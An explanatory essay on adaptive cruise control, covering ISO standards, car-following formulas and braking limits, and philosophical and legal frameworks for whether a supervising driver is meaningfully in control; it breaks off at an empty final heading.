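# Adaptive cruise control and the limits of meaningful human oversight

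## What does adaptive cruise control do, and what does it leave to the driver?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed set by the driver and slows the car to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. Conventional cruise control only holds the speed, so the driver has to brake for traffic. The current edition of the international standard for ACC, ISO 15622 (ISO, *Intelligent transport systems*, 2018), gives the aim as relieving the driver "in a convenient manner", mainly on motorways.

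In a typical case, a driver is doing 108 km/h in the middle lane with ACC on and both feet on the floor. A slightly slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead. ACC cuts the engine power and applies the brakes without needing the driver's approval. The driver can let this happen, press the brake pedal to brake harder, or press the accelerator, which makes the system release the brakes. Usually the driver just watches, and some seconds later the car is following the new car at the same distance as before.

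The driver never agreed to that braking, but could have overruled it at any moment. Regulators hold the driver responsible for what happens while ACC is on, which is much easier to defend if the power to overrule keeps the driver in control of the car. Whether it does depends largely on what the system does by itself and how it responds when the driver presses a pedal.

### From the radar to the brakes

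ACC mainly needs to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. Many cars do this with a radar and a camera together, the arrangement that James (2026) describes in *The tech behind your car's adaptive cruise control*. ISO (2010), the previous edition of the standard, required the sensors to measure out to the distance that the car covers in its longest following time at its highest speed setting. For a car with a top setting of 144 km/h and a longest following time of 2.2 seconds, that is 88 metres.

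The system then picks the vehicle to follow. Several may be in view on a three-lane road, and the system has to pick the one in the car's own path. The driver has no part in this choice and may not see it. The 2010 edition recommended, but did not require, a display showing that ACC had detected a vehicle. It required the car to show the driver only whether the system was active and what speed it was set to.

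Some things ACC may ignore altogether. The standard does not oblige it to react to stationary or slow-moving objects, where "slow" means below 1 m/s or a tenth of the car's own speed, whichever is higher. At 108 km/h, that covers anything doing less than about 11 km/h. ACC that works at all speeds will try to stop behind a car that it has already been tracking. A car that was standing still when it first came into view is another matter, and a manufacturer may build a system that does not respond to it, provided that at least the owner's manual mentions this. (Sensors can also miss a vehicle that the system is meant to follow, or report one that isn't there, which is a separate problem.)

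With a vehicle to follow, the system works out how far back the car ought to be. The usual rule is:

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

The time gap is the number of seconds the car would need to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. Why not simply keep a fixed number of metres? Because, as Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre (2019), in *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*, explain, a queue of cars keeping a fixed distance is unstable: a small slowdown at the front can grow as it travels back. Manufacturers usually offer time gaps between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds. ISO makes 0.8 seconds the minimum and requires at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2. For the standstill distance, the older standard for all-speed systems, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2009), set a minimum of 2 metres. (Strictly, the ISO documents take the larger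 of the two distances as the minimum where the usual rule adds them. At motorway speed the difference is a couple of metres.)

A second rule turns the gap into a command to speed up or slow down:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + *k*₂ × (speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

The first term corrects the gap when it is too long or too short. The second reacts to closing speed, so the car starts braking for slower traffic before the gap becomes much too short. Engineers choose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂. In one common version, which Tordeux and colleagues call the constant time gap model, *k*₂ is 1 divided by the time gap, and *k*₁ is *k*₂ divided by a "relaxation time", which sets how quickly the system corrects the gap.

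The car in the motorway episode is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a standstill distance of 2 metres, so its desired gap is 2 + 1.5 × 30 = 47 metres. Another car pulls in 30 metres ahead at 27 m/s, which makes the gap 17 metres too short and the closing speed 3 m/s. With an illustrative relaxation time of 10 seconds, *k*₁ is 1/15 and *k*₂ is 1/1.5. The gap term is then −17/15, or about −1.1 m/s², and the speed term is −3/1.5, or −2.0 m/s². The car therefore brakes at about 3.1 m/s², which everyone in it will feel. Most of that braking comes from the difference in speed.

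If the newcomer had been travelling at 33 m/s instead, the speed term would have changed to +2.0. The rule would then have produced a slight acceleration towards a car that was 17 metres too close, because that car was pulling away. But ACC would not have sped up if the driver's set speed was 30 m/s, because it treats the set speed as a maximum.

The command goes to the engine or motor and, if necessary, to the brakes. Tordeux and colleagues put the delay from sensing to response at half a second to a second, long enough for the gap in the example to shrink by another 1.5 to 3 metres. They also show that with such a delay the constant time gap model damps disturbances in a queue of cars only if the time gap is more than twice the delay. Even a half-second delay therefore requires a time gap of more than 1 second, and the shortest permitted setting is 0.8 seconds. A driver who picks that setting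 may be helping to cause a traffic jam without any indication of it on the dashboard.

### How hard it may brake

ISO 15622 limits how hard ACC may brake, and the limit has risen over the years. The first edition (ISO, 2002) allowed an average of 3.0 m/s² over two seconds, and the 2010 edition raised this to 3.5 m/s². The 2018 edition incorporated the separate standard for all-speed systems, and its limit depends on speed. Tordeux and colleagues give it as 5 m/s², falling to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises. Nalic, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, report that the all-speed standard allowed 5 m/s² below 18 km/h and 3.5 m/s² above 72 km/h. That standard also limited how quickly braking could increase. Above 72 km/h the limit was 2.5 m/s² per second, so ACC needs about 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed. A fourth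 edition of ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems*, is in draft and will replace the 2018 edition.

Everyday braking is far below these figures. *Effect of adaptive cruise control on fuel consumption in real-world driving conditions* found a median deceleration of 0.2 m/s² in braking events under ACC, compared with 0.18 m/s² for human drivers. A driver could therefore go a long time without reaching the cap and not know where it is, even though the standard requires the owner's manual to state how hard the system can brake.

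The cap on ACC's braking matters in emergencies. Nalic and colleagues put a driver's comfortable braking at up to 3.5 m/s² and emergency braking between 3.5 and 8.5 m/s², so at motorway speed ACC reaches its limit roughly where emergency braking starts. Slowing from 108 to 72 km/h takes about 71 metres at 3.5 m/s² and about 29 at 8.5. If the other vehicle in the example had cut in 20 metres ahead at 24 m/s, the rule would have required braking at 5.8 m/s², but the system could have delivered only 3.5. Any harder braking has to come from the driver or from automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts only briefly when a crash looks likely.

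### What the driver decides, and what the pedals do

The driver makes the main choices beforehand: whether to switch ACC on, what speed to set and, on most cars, which time gap to keep. The standard also lets a manufacturer leave the gap to the system. The system then determines when to hold the set speed and when to follow another vehicle, which vehicle to follow, and how hard to brake or accelerate. In effect, the driver has approved a policy that the system applies to situations the driver had not seen when choosing it.

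ACC is either off, on stand-by or active. On stand-by, it is ready but controls nothing. The driver can act on an active system in three ways, with rather different effects.

Under the 2010 edition, pressing the brake pedal switches ACC to stand-by at least when the driver is asking for more braking than the system is already applying. A light press during heavier automatic braking therefore need not switch ACC to stand-by. Once ACC is on stand-by, the driver has to reactivate it.

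When the driver presses the accelerator, the engine follows the driver's or the system's power demand, whichever is greater. If the driver's is greater, the system must release the brakes at once. The 2010 edition says that this "always gives the driver authority to override" the system's control of engine power. But ACC normally stays active during the override and takes over again when the driver releases the pedal. The rules for both pedals are unchanged from the first edition, published in 2002.

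The cancel button puts ACC on stand-by. The car begins to coast if the system was driving it forward. If the system was braking, it releases the brakes, which a driver reaching for a "stop" button in a hurry would not want.

Under the ISO standard, pressing the brake ends the system's control, while pressing the accelerator only interrupts it. China has a mandatory standard for systems that combine ACC with steering, due to take effect in January 2027, that treats braking differently. *L2强标落地* (王, 2026) reports that it allows such a system to return to its set speed by itself after the driver brakes, provided the braking took no more than 30 km/h off the speed within two seconds. A driver who brakes lightly because something ahead looks wrong may then find the car speeding up again. The driver can still override the system by braking, but may have less control over the following ten seconds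 than under the ISO rule.

### Who is driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, a scheme most of the industry uses. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines Level 0 as no driving automation. A Level 0 car may still have warnings and automatic emergency braking, which SAE doesn't count as driving automation because they act only briefly. At Level 1, the system continuously controls either speed or steering, as ACC alone does. At Level 2, it controls both, typically by combining ACC with lane centring, which steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Engineers often call these two levels partial automation. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the human must take over when prompted.

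The legal and practical dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, according to the SAE chart reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), "you are driving" even if your feet are off the pedals and your hands are doing nothing, and you "must constantly supervise". *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes all three levels below Level 3 as "You drive, you monitor".

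Adding lane centring to ACC leaves the driver's duty the same as at Level 1. With ACC alone the driver still has to steer, which gives some reason to look at the road, but with lane centring the car can follow a bend and keep its distance with no physical input from the driver. *Hands-free assisted driving megatest* (McNamara, 2026) describes driver assistance that now does this on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel. According to 王, 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China this year have combined speed and steering assistance.

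The SAE levels describe roles, which SAE assigns according to the design of the system, whatever the person in the seat is actually doing. In SAE's own example, a driver using ACC who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver", even while neglecting it. The engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system need not warn anyone of a problem. The human is supposed to notice it and prevent the crash, and often gets the blame if the crash happens anyway. Koopman adds that an advanced Level 2 car could be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi, and still count as Level 2 because its manufacturer says that a human is responsible for safety. This seems right, and it means we can infer from the label "Level 2" who has to supervise, but not whether that person is managing to.

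### Four everyday terms

People who write about the human role in automation rely on a few terms but disagree about their exact definitions. The everyday meanings are enough to describe a car.

Pre-approval means that the system cannot act until a human agrees to the action. ACC brakes without pre-approval, but it used to need it to move off after a stop. Under the 2009 standard for all-speed systems, a car that had stopped in a queue could not start again until the driver asked it to. The 2018 edition dropped the ban on automatic starts, so a manufacturer can now let the car pull away by itself. In such a car, the driver can stop a start but no longer has to approve it.

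An intervention is any human act that stops, changes or replaces what the system would otherwise do, such as pressing cancel or lowering the set speed. An override is an intervention in which the driver's pedal or steering input takes precedence over the system's command.

A human is in the loop if the system needs their input before it produces an output, and on the loop if the system acts by default while they watch and can intervene. A driver using only adaptive cruise control is on the loop for speed but still does all the steering. Adding lane centring puts the driver on the loop for steering too.

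## Does the power to intervene put the driver in control?

A driver using ACC can brake, accelerate or switch the system off at any moment. Researchers who have tried to define the human role precisely disagree on what to call it, though it is natural to say the driver is in control. Some would describe this driver as "in the loop" and others as "on the loop", and on one reading of a third scheme, the driver does little more than stand by to switch the system off.

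In the motorway cut-in, ACC brakes at about 3.1 m/s² for a slower car that has pulled in 30 metres ahead. The driver sees the other car, sees that the braking is enough, and rightly does nothing. Was the driver in control of that braking? This driver can be compared with one in the same situation who is looking at a phone, and with the driver of an older car whose ACC has stopped in a queue and won't move off until the driver prompts it.

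### Approval and veto

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) ranks automation on a ten-level scale that is still influential. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The paper applies the scale separately to each stage of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action, so one machine can be at different levels for different stages.

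The human's permission stops being necessary in the middle of the scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The older car waiting in the queue is at level 5 for the decision to move off.

Braking is harder to place on the scale. ACC brakes without first announcing it and waiting for objections, and the driver can overrule it while it brakes. That seems to put it at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human. But levels 7 to 10 differ only in how much the computer tells the human. None of them describes a driver who can stop the braking partway through, so the scale doesn't cover the power that ACC drivers have.

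Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, have a different complaint about the scale. They think the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the human's role in kind, and isn't just one more increment of machine authority, because at level 5 the machine acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes.

The distinction between requiring a driver's approval and allowing a veto seems right, and it matters most when the driver isn't paying attention. When a stopped queue starts moving, a car that needs approval will wait until the driver gives it, while a car that only allows a veto will drive off unless the driver intervenes.

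### In the loop or on the loop

Baum and Laux build their definitions on this difference and stay close to the everyday meanings of the terms. A human in the loop is necessary for a process to produce any output, and a human on the loop can correct a process that runs by default. But a person is in or on the loop only relative to a given decision process, and a correction can change the process itself as well as its output.

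By these definitions, our driver is on the loop for the braking, because the car would have slowed down with or without them. If they had pressed the pedal and braked harder, they would have become a necessary cause of that particular outcome. But their role in the process would have stayed the same, since ACC will brake without them the next time a car cuts in.

The important words are "with respect to a decision process". Baum and Laux illustrate them with an automated car that makes several kinds of decision:

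- The car needs the human to confirm each lane change. For lane changes, the human is in the loop.
- The car picks its own route around traffic, and the human can overrule it. For routing, the human is on the loop.
- The car brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it. Here the human isn't meaningfully on the loop in real time.
- The human may be able to adjust how sensitive the emergency braking is, or at what distance it triggers. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement: the human shapes in advance what the car may do, even though they can't step in when it happens.

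So "Is the driver in the loop?" has no answer until someone says which decision they mean. The same is true of ACC. The driver has to switch the system on and set a speed before it does anything, which puts the driver in the loop for those choices. For braking behind a car that cuts in, the driver is on the loop. Choosing the time gap is anticipatory, because it governs situations that haven't happened yet and the driver can revise it after seeing how the car behaves. (Baum and Laux insist on that last condition. A choice that nobody can revisit later counts as design.)

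In this cut-in, the time gap the driver sets in advance has little effect on how hard the car brakes. With the usual rule and the same illustrative relaxation time of 10 seconds, the car brakes at 3.1 m/s² on a time gap of 1.5 seconds. It would brake at about 3.3 m/s² on the shortest common setting, 0.8 seconds, and at 3.1 m/s² on the longest, 2.2 seconds. A longer time gap leaves the car further short of its desired distance, but it also makes the rule respond more gently, and here the two effects nearly cancel. The setting does determine the final following distance, which is about 24 metres on the shortest setting and about 61 metres on the longest.

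That near-cancellation is partly luck. If the car cutting in had been doing 108 km/h, the same speed as the driver, the driver's car would have braked at 1.7 m/s² on the longest setting and not at all on the shortest. But few drivers could work out in advance when the setting will matter. The engineers' choices may matter more. Drivers cannot adjust the relaxation time, for example, and if the engineers had set it to 5 seconds, the rule would have called for braking at 4.3 m/s² in the original cut-in, above the 3.5 m/s² that the ISO standard allows at this speed.

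### A wider loop

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use "in the loop" more broadly. They count anyone who takes part in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make, which includes anyone who can change the decision, approve it or put it into effect. They explicitly include people whom others would describe as on the loop. Our driver is therefore in the loop for the braking, and so is the driver looking at the phone, because the definition doesn't require the person to be good at the job.

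Crootof and colleagues deliberately included ineffective humans in their definition. They found that laws putting a human into an automated process often don't ensure that the person can do what the lawmakers want, and a narrower definition would have hidden this problem. One of their examples is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines ACC with lane centring. The US road safety regulator found sixteen instances in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. A driver who gets the car back that late still counts as in the loop, so the phrase should not reassure us.

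Crootof and colleagues also call their own definition misleading, because whether a human is in the loop depends on how someone describes the task. In their example of a lift, if the task is moving the lift to the requested floor, there has been no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared. If the task includes deciding which floor to go to, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. Similarly, a driver using ACC who has chosen the road, the lane and the speed looks very much in charge of the journey, but much less in charge of the two seconds after another car cuts in.

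They would also look beyond the driver. The engineers who set a car's risk tolerances influence what it does, as do the officials who lay out the roads and the inspectors who suggest improvements after a crash. This is true, and regulators should probably consider all of these people. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether the driver is in control, because on a wide enough view everyone is in the loop.

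### What the driver can change

A more specific question is how much drivers can change when they do intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) answers this with an idea from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can calculate in principle. It models the machine as a program that sometimes consults an outside source, called an oracle. The human plays the oracle, and the program has to carry on with whatever answer it gets.

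Some of these consultations make no difference. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a "real query" as a point where the program can branch depending on the human's answer, and where the branches don't all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The human can also give an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output, but this ability alone doesn't make a query real.

This gives three types of arrangement. In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries, so the human can only let it run or stop it. In endpoint action, the program makes one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. In involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit.

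A route planner could work in any of these ways. If the driver accepts or rejects a single suggested route, that is trivial monitoring. If the driver picks from several, that is endpoint action. If the driver answers a series of questions about when they are travelling, who else is coming and what they need to bring, with each question depending on earlier answers, that is involved interaction.

Which of these describes a driver using ACC depends on what the driver's inputs do. ACC doesn't request any input from the driver while it is running, but that doesn't rule them all out, because Chiodo and colleagues also count interventions that the machine didn't request. They argue that what prompts an intervention makes no computational difference.

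Pressing the brake hard enough puts ACC on stand-by, which is close to the emergency stop. If the driver had only the brake pedal and the cancel button, their role could fairly be described as trivial monitoring. But the driver can also press the accelerator, which interrupts ACC only until it resumes from the car's new speed and position, or raise the set speed, which gives it a different target. In both cases ACC keeps running but behaves differently. These inputs are real queries, and the driver can make as many as they like, so using ACC should count as involved interaction.

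Chiodo and colleagues might not accept this. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while driving itself, with an employee at the wheel who could brake or steer at any time. They class that arrangement as trivial monitoring because the employee couldn't change the system's decisions in more complex ways. By the same reasoning, an ACC driver's ability to intervene with the pedals would seem trivial too.

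Touching the controls of the Uber car switched off its self-driving mode, whereas an ACC driver can redirect the system and leave it on. This difference is real, but the classification is still awkward, because an employee who swerved around the pedestrian would have changed where the car went, which is what people care about. The swerve counts as merely stopping the process only if "the process" means the software's calculations. If it means the car's path, the swerve changes the output.

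When a car stopped in a queue of traffic can't move off without the driver's permission, Baum and Laux consider the driver to be in the loop, meaning a necessary part of the process. Chiodo and colleagues describe a human who can only accept or reject a single proposal as doing trivial monitoring, the weakest role they discuss. Both descriptions are fair, because the car can't move off without the driver's approval, but the driver has no say in how it moves.

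Approval can also become a habit. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, if any. The stakes in a traffic jam are much lower, but a driver telling the car to move off for the fortieth time is probably not weighing the decision either. Pre-approval therefore does not always give a human more control than a power to intervene. An attentive driver with a brake, an accelerator and a speed setting can change the car's behaviour more than one who can only tell it to go.

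However, "involved interaction" describes only what the driver could do. Someone who sets the speed and the time gap on joining the motorway and then touches nothing for an hour has in effect answered one question. Chiodo and colleagues make a similar point about a route planner that asks a fixed list of questions. Mathematically, it could replace them all with one long question at the end. They list tiredness, misplaced trust in the machine and lack of time to react separately, as ways an arrangement can fail.

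They also point out that deeper involvement makes responsibility harder to trace. Suppose a driver raises the set speed, briefly presses the accelerator to close up on a lorry and lets go, and the system then brakes too late to avoid a crash. The driver and the system both contributed to the crash, and it may be hard to say how much each did.

### Control or oversight?

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) sort human involvement into control and oversight by when it happens and what it is for. Control is operational, happens before or during the machine's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or belongs to policy and management, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to avoid future ones. So a driver who brakes is exercising control, while a crash investigator or a regulator ordering a recall is exercising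 oversight.

Manheim and Homewood don't keep to this division between control and oversight. They also describe "active oversight", in which a human monitors the system in real time and either intervenes or fixes the failures they find. This also describes the driver, so real-time supervision counts as both control and oversight, and the driver's behaviour doesn't determine which term applies. Manheim and Homewood partly concede this when they say that oversight can prevent failures only by means of control, and that systems in which the human's share of the work varies blur the distinction.

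Manheim and Homewood address this by asking where the system ends. They imagine an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty products. The same factory can be described as a system of machinery that the inspector oversees from outside, or as a larger system with the inspector in the loop. They say that management can choose either description, but that the choice can affect how people run the system.

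For a car, the boundary can go around ACC alone, which makes the driver its overseer, or around the car and driver together, which makes the driver part of the controls. The wider boundary looks better for judging safety, because a manufacturer that relies on the driver to brake harder than ACC can is treating the driver as a component, and should have evidence that the component works. Manheim and Homewood ask for something like this. They say that anyone who relies on a human supervisor should write down when the arrangement is feasible and how it can fail, rather than just state that there is a human in the loop.

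A self-driving car may rely on a driver on board who can take over if rain cuts visibility or a sensor fails. Suppose the operator then starts using the car to transport children alone. The unchanged car may still have a brake pedal and a steering wheel, but nobody inside can use them, so the oversight that the design relied on no longer exists. A car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions has a similar weakness, because it needs someone to notice that it has stopped, and there may be no such person on a delivery run with nobody inside.

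An ordinary car with ACC should have a licensed adult in the driver's seat, but the design relies on that person being able to take over, not just being present. While the driver reads a message, even for a few seconds, the car effectively has no one who can take over.

### The driver who watches and does nothing

The driver who watched the cut-in and rightly left the pedals alone did what a good supervisor should do. But if control means causing what happens, this driver doesn't seem to have been in control, since the car would have braked the same way with nobody watching.

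Baum and Laux distinguish two cases. If the system needs the human's endorsement before it acts, giving it is a contribution like any other, however routine, and the human is in the loop. If the system doesn't need endorsement, a human who watches without intervening makes no difference to that particular output, but would have stopped it if it had been defective. They say that much of effective oversight consists of this sort of watching.

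Philosophers have argued about almost the same driver for decades. In 1978 Harry Frankfurt described a man coasting downhill in a car who is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt thought the man was still guiding the car because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" (quoted in Carter) and could have done so more or less effectively. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) defends this approach against the older theory that an action is a movement with the right sort of mental cause. If Frankfurt is right, the power to intervene may be all that control requires.

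*Agentially Controlled Action* uses breathing to argue that the ability to intervene is not enough for control. Most of the time, people breathe without doing anything about it. Sensors track oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in the blood, the brainstem compares them with what the body needs, and muscles adjust the next breath. A person can intervene whenever they like by holding their breath or taking a deeper one. If that ability were enough for control, everyone would be in control of every breath they took, perhaps even while asleep. That seems wrong, because the brainstem is in control until the person takes over.

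Defenders of Frankfurt's view can reply that people have only limited control over processes like breathing and blinking, since nobody can stop either for good. Di Nucci and the philosopher Yair Levy have both made this point. But people can override other automatic processes for as long as they like. A determined person could consciously manage their posture all day, but that doesn't mean they are managing it when they aren't paying attention to it.

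Breathing is a closer match for ACC than Frankfurt's own example of a coasting car. Gravity doesn't correct anything, so a coasting car stays on course only if conditions happen to be right or the driver acts. Like the breathing system, ACC has a sensor, a target and a means of correcting deviations from that target. The reply about limited control doesn't help here, because a driver can switch ACC off and leave it off. If a person isn't in control of a breath they could have changed, then being able to overrule ACC's braking doesn't seem enough to put the driver in control of it.

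Attention could make the difference. *Agentially Controlled Action* proposes that the driver going downhill is less passive than they look, because they are following the car's speed and path, predicting where it will go, and deciding from moment to moment that nothing needs to change. The driver does all of this without moving a pedal. On this view, a driver who starts to replay an argument at work, or shuts their eyes, stops doing these things and is no longer in control, even though the brake is as close to their foot as before.

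This seems right about both of our drivers. The one who watched the cut-in was in control, at least of whether the braking continued, and the one with the phone was not. A follower of Frankfurt could agree by saying that someone absorbed in a phone isn't really "prepared to intervene". So the two sides may agree about driving even though they disagree about breathing, and neither has to claim that a working brake pedal is enough to put the driver in control.

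In practice, though, a record of the car's speed and the driver's inputs can't show which of the two drivers was watching the road, because ACC brakes at 3.1 m/s² in both cars and neither driver touches a pedal.

### User and overseer

The driver using ACC is also the person who is supposed to watch it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a system consciously, and who can intervene when necessary to substantially reduce the risks it creates. This is a much higher standard than being on the loop, which requires only that intervention be possible. Whether ordinary drivers meet the higher standard depends on what they know, what they can see and how much time they have.

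Baum and Laux point out that the driver of an automated car has two roles at once. The driver is in the loop for the destination, because the car can't choose one without them, and on the loop for the driving, which they are meant to supervise. These roles are compatible, and being involved keeps a person engaged and familiar with the system, but it can also compromise their independence. A driver who is late for a meeting may set a high speed and the shortest time gap. That driver then has to judge whether the car is following too closely, and has a reason to think it isn't.

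Long use of ACC could also weaken the driver's independent judgment. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who has long used a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and whose own judgment of who is in danger has gradually come to resemble the system's predictions. The clinician can still overrule the system but no longer assesses it independently. Similarly, a driver who has followed other cars at the distance ACC keeps for years may come to feel that this distance is safe, and would then struggle to notice if it was too short.

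Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. One is for the system to show the human where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark. The other is to add a second overseer who isn't also a user, and who reviews patterns across many decisions. For cars, this could be a manufacturer or regulator with data from a whole fleet. If a model tended to brake late for motorcycles, an analyst might notice after a few thousand cases, while most drivers would never see enough of them to tell. But the analyst can't brake when another car cuts in, so the driver is still the only supervisor available at that moment. Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension.

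### The verdicts compared

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different decisions in mind or draw the boundary of the system in different places. The rest is about what matters in the human's role, and the second column of the table lists these views.

| | What decides the verdict | ACC brakes for a cut-in while the driver watches | ACC waits for the driver before moving off | ACC brakes while the driver looks at a phone |
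|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | How much authority the machine has | Above level 6 | Level 5 | Above level 6 |
| Baum and Laux | Whether the output needs the human | On the loop | In the loop | On the loop, but not overseeing effectively |
| Crootof and colleagues | Whether the human can affect this decision | In the loop | In the loop | In the loop |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Whether the human can do more than stop the machine | Involved interaction, or trivial monitoring if the driver can only brake or cancel | Trivial monitoring | Same as when the driver watches |
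| Manheim and Homewood | When the human acts, and what for | Control or active oversight, depending on the boundary | Control | Same labels, but not meaningful supervision |
| *Agentially Controlled Action* | Whether the human is actually attending | In control | In control, if attending | Not in control |

Under the four definitions and the ten-level scale, a driver who picks up a phone keeps the same basic label as one who is watching the road, because the labels describe what the human is able to do. The power to intervene is therefore enough to classify the driver as a supervisor. But to control the braking, the driver also has to be paying attention and have enough time to act on what they see.

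## What must a supervisor have for oversight to work?

A driver can watch the road closely, have time to react and still fail as a supervisor, because the brakes have failed or because nobody told them that ACC may ignore a stationary lorry. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) try to list everything a supervisor needs. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and argue that people can reliably avert a danger only if some action would avert it, they know about both the danger and the action, they can carry the action out, and they want to. They call these four conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and define a supervisor as effective if and only if the supervisor meets all of them.

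### Four ways to fail

Causal power is the ability to make enough of a difference to whatever matters in the situation, which for ACC is usually the gap to the vehicle ahead. A driver whose brake pedal doesn't work lacks it, however alert they are. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option. The term doesn't cover options that are merely unattractive, such as stopping on an empty motorway, which a driver with working brakes could still do.

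Even with working brakes, causal power comes in degrees. At 108 km/h, emergency braking at 8.5 m/s² stops a car in about 53 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time. A driver who starts braking 45 metres from a stationary lorry, with no room to steer round it, can't prevent a crash but can make it much less severe by slowing to about 42 km/h before impact.

A supervisor has epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The driver needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong and how using the pedals would help. Suppose the radar loses the car ahead and the dashboard doesn't change. This is a silent failure, meaning that the system doesn't report it. The driver is rested and willing, and the brakes work. When the car ahead slows down, ACC should brake but doesn't, and for the first moments the driver can't tell whether it is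 about to brake or won't brake at all.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A drowsy driver may see brake lights and know what they mean, but fall asleep before braking. Boredom can also weaken self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, and they count that oversight as ineffective. A reflex can still be a real decision, in their view, as when someone hits a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would have injured a colleague. The same presumably applies to a driver who brakes before thinking.

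A supervisor with fitting intentions aims to reduce the risk while giving reasonable weight to other things. A driver may have good brakes, know that the car needs watching and be able to leave the phone alone, but still lack fitting intentions because they would rather answer a text.

Real failures seldom involve only one condition. Once the texting driver looks down, they also lose epistemic access, and a driver who is nodding off will miss most of what happens on the road. Sterz and colleagues accept that the conditions overlap. They say that "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time, could be a failure of self-control or of intentions. The difference matters for drivers because the threat of a fine may change someone's intentions but can't do much for someone who can no longer concentrate.

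### Responsibility and the driver who fell asleep

Sterz and colleagues claim that the first three conditions are exactly what makes a person morally responsible. In their formula, effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The driver who texts meets the first three conditions and fails the fourth, so they are responsible for the risk but no good at reducing it. The driver with the dead pedal wants to help and can't, so they are neither effective nor responsible. (This is about moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for the law.)

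A sleeping driver is a harder test of the definition. Suppose a tired driver passes a motorway service area, switches on ACC and lane centring, and decides to let the car drive. Ten minutes later the driver is asleep and the car runs into a queue of traffic. The sleeping driver doesn't know about the queue and can't decide to brake, so by the definition the driver isn't responsible at the moment of the crash, which sounds absurd.

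The obvious solution is to look at an earlier moment. Sterz and colleagues say that their definition also covers the past, so a person was responsible if they had causal power, knowledge and self-control at the time. At the service area, the driver could have stopped, knew they were tired and was awake enough to choose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, apply the same reasoning to a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. This wouldn't apply if someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea.

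This repair gives the right result for the driver but creates a problem for the formula. Suppose the driver sincerely wanted a safe journey and thought the car would do better than a tired human. They are then responsible for the crash and had good intentions, so the formula seems to count them as an effective supervisor while they were asleep. To avoid this, responsibility and effectiveness have to refer to the same moment. The driver could have prevented the crash at eleven o'clock but not at ten past. Sterz and colleagues could probably accept that restriction.

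If the driver honestly thought that the car could deal with a queue by itself, they lacked sufficient knowledge even at the service area. The definition, read literally, then excuses them, even if the warning was on the first page of a manual they never opened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by asking whether a person understands the system or "is in the position to understand" it. That test is better for assigning blame but worse for judging supervision, since what a driver could have read in the manual doesn't help them brake. Responsibility and effectiveness seem to set slightly different requirements for a driver's knowledge, so the formula is at best a close approximation.

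Some of the responsibility may also lie with other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance. The pilot ought to check in advance that the system will let them do their duty, and its designers ought to make that check possible. This check is hard to make for ACC, because a buyer learns very little from a twenty-minute test drive about how alert they will be after three hours on a motorway. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility in such cases, provided each party had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with the risk.

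### Tracking and tracing

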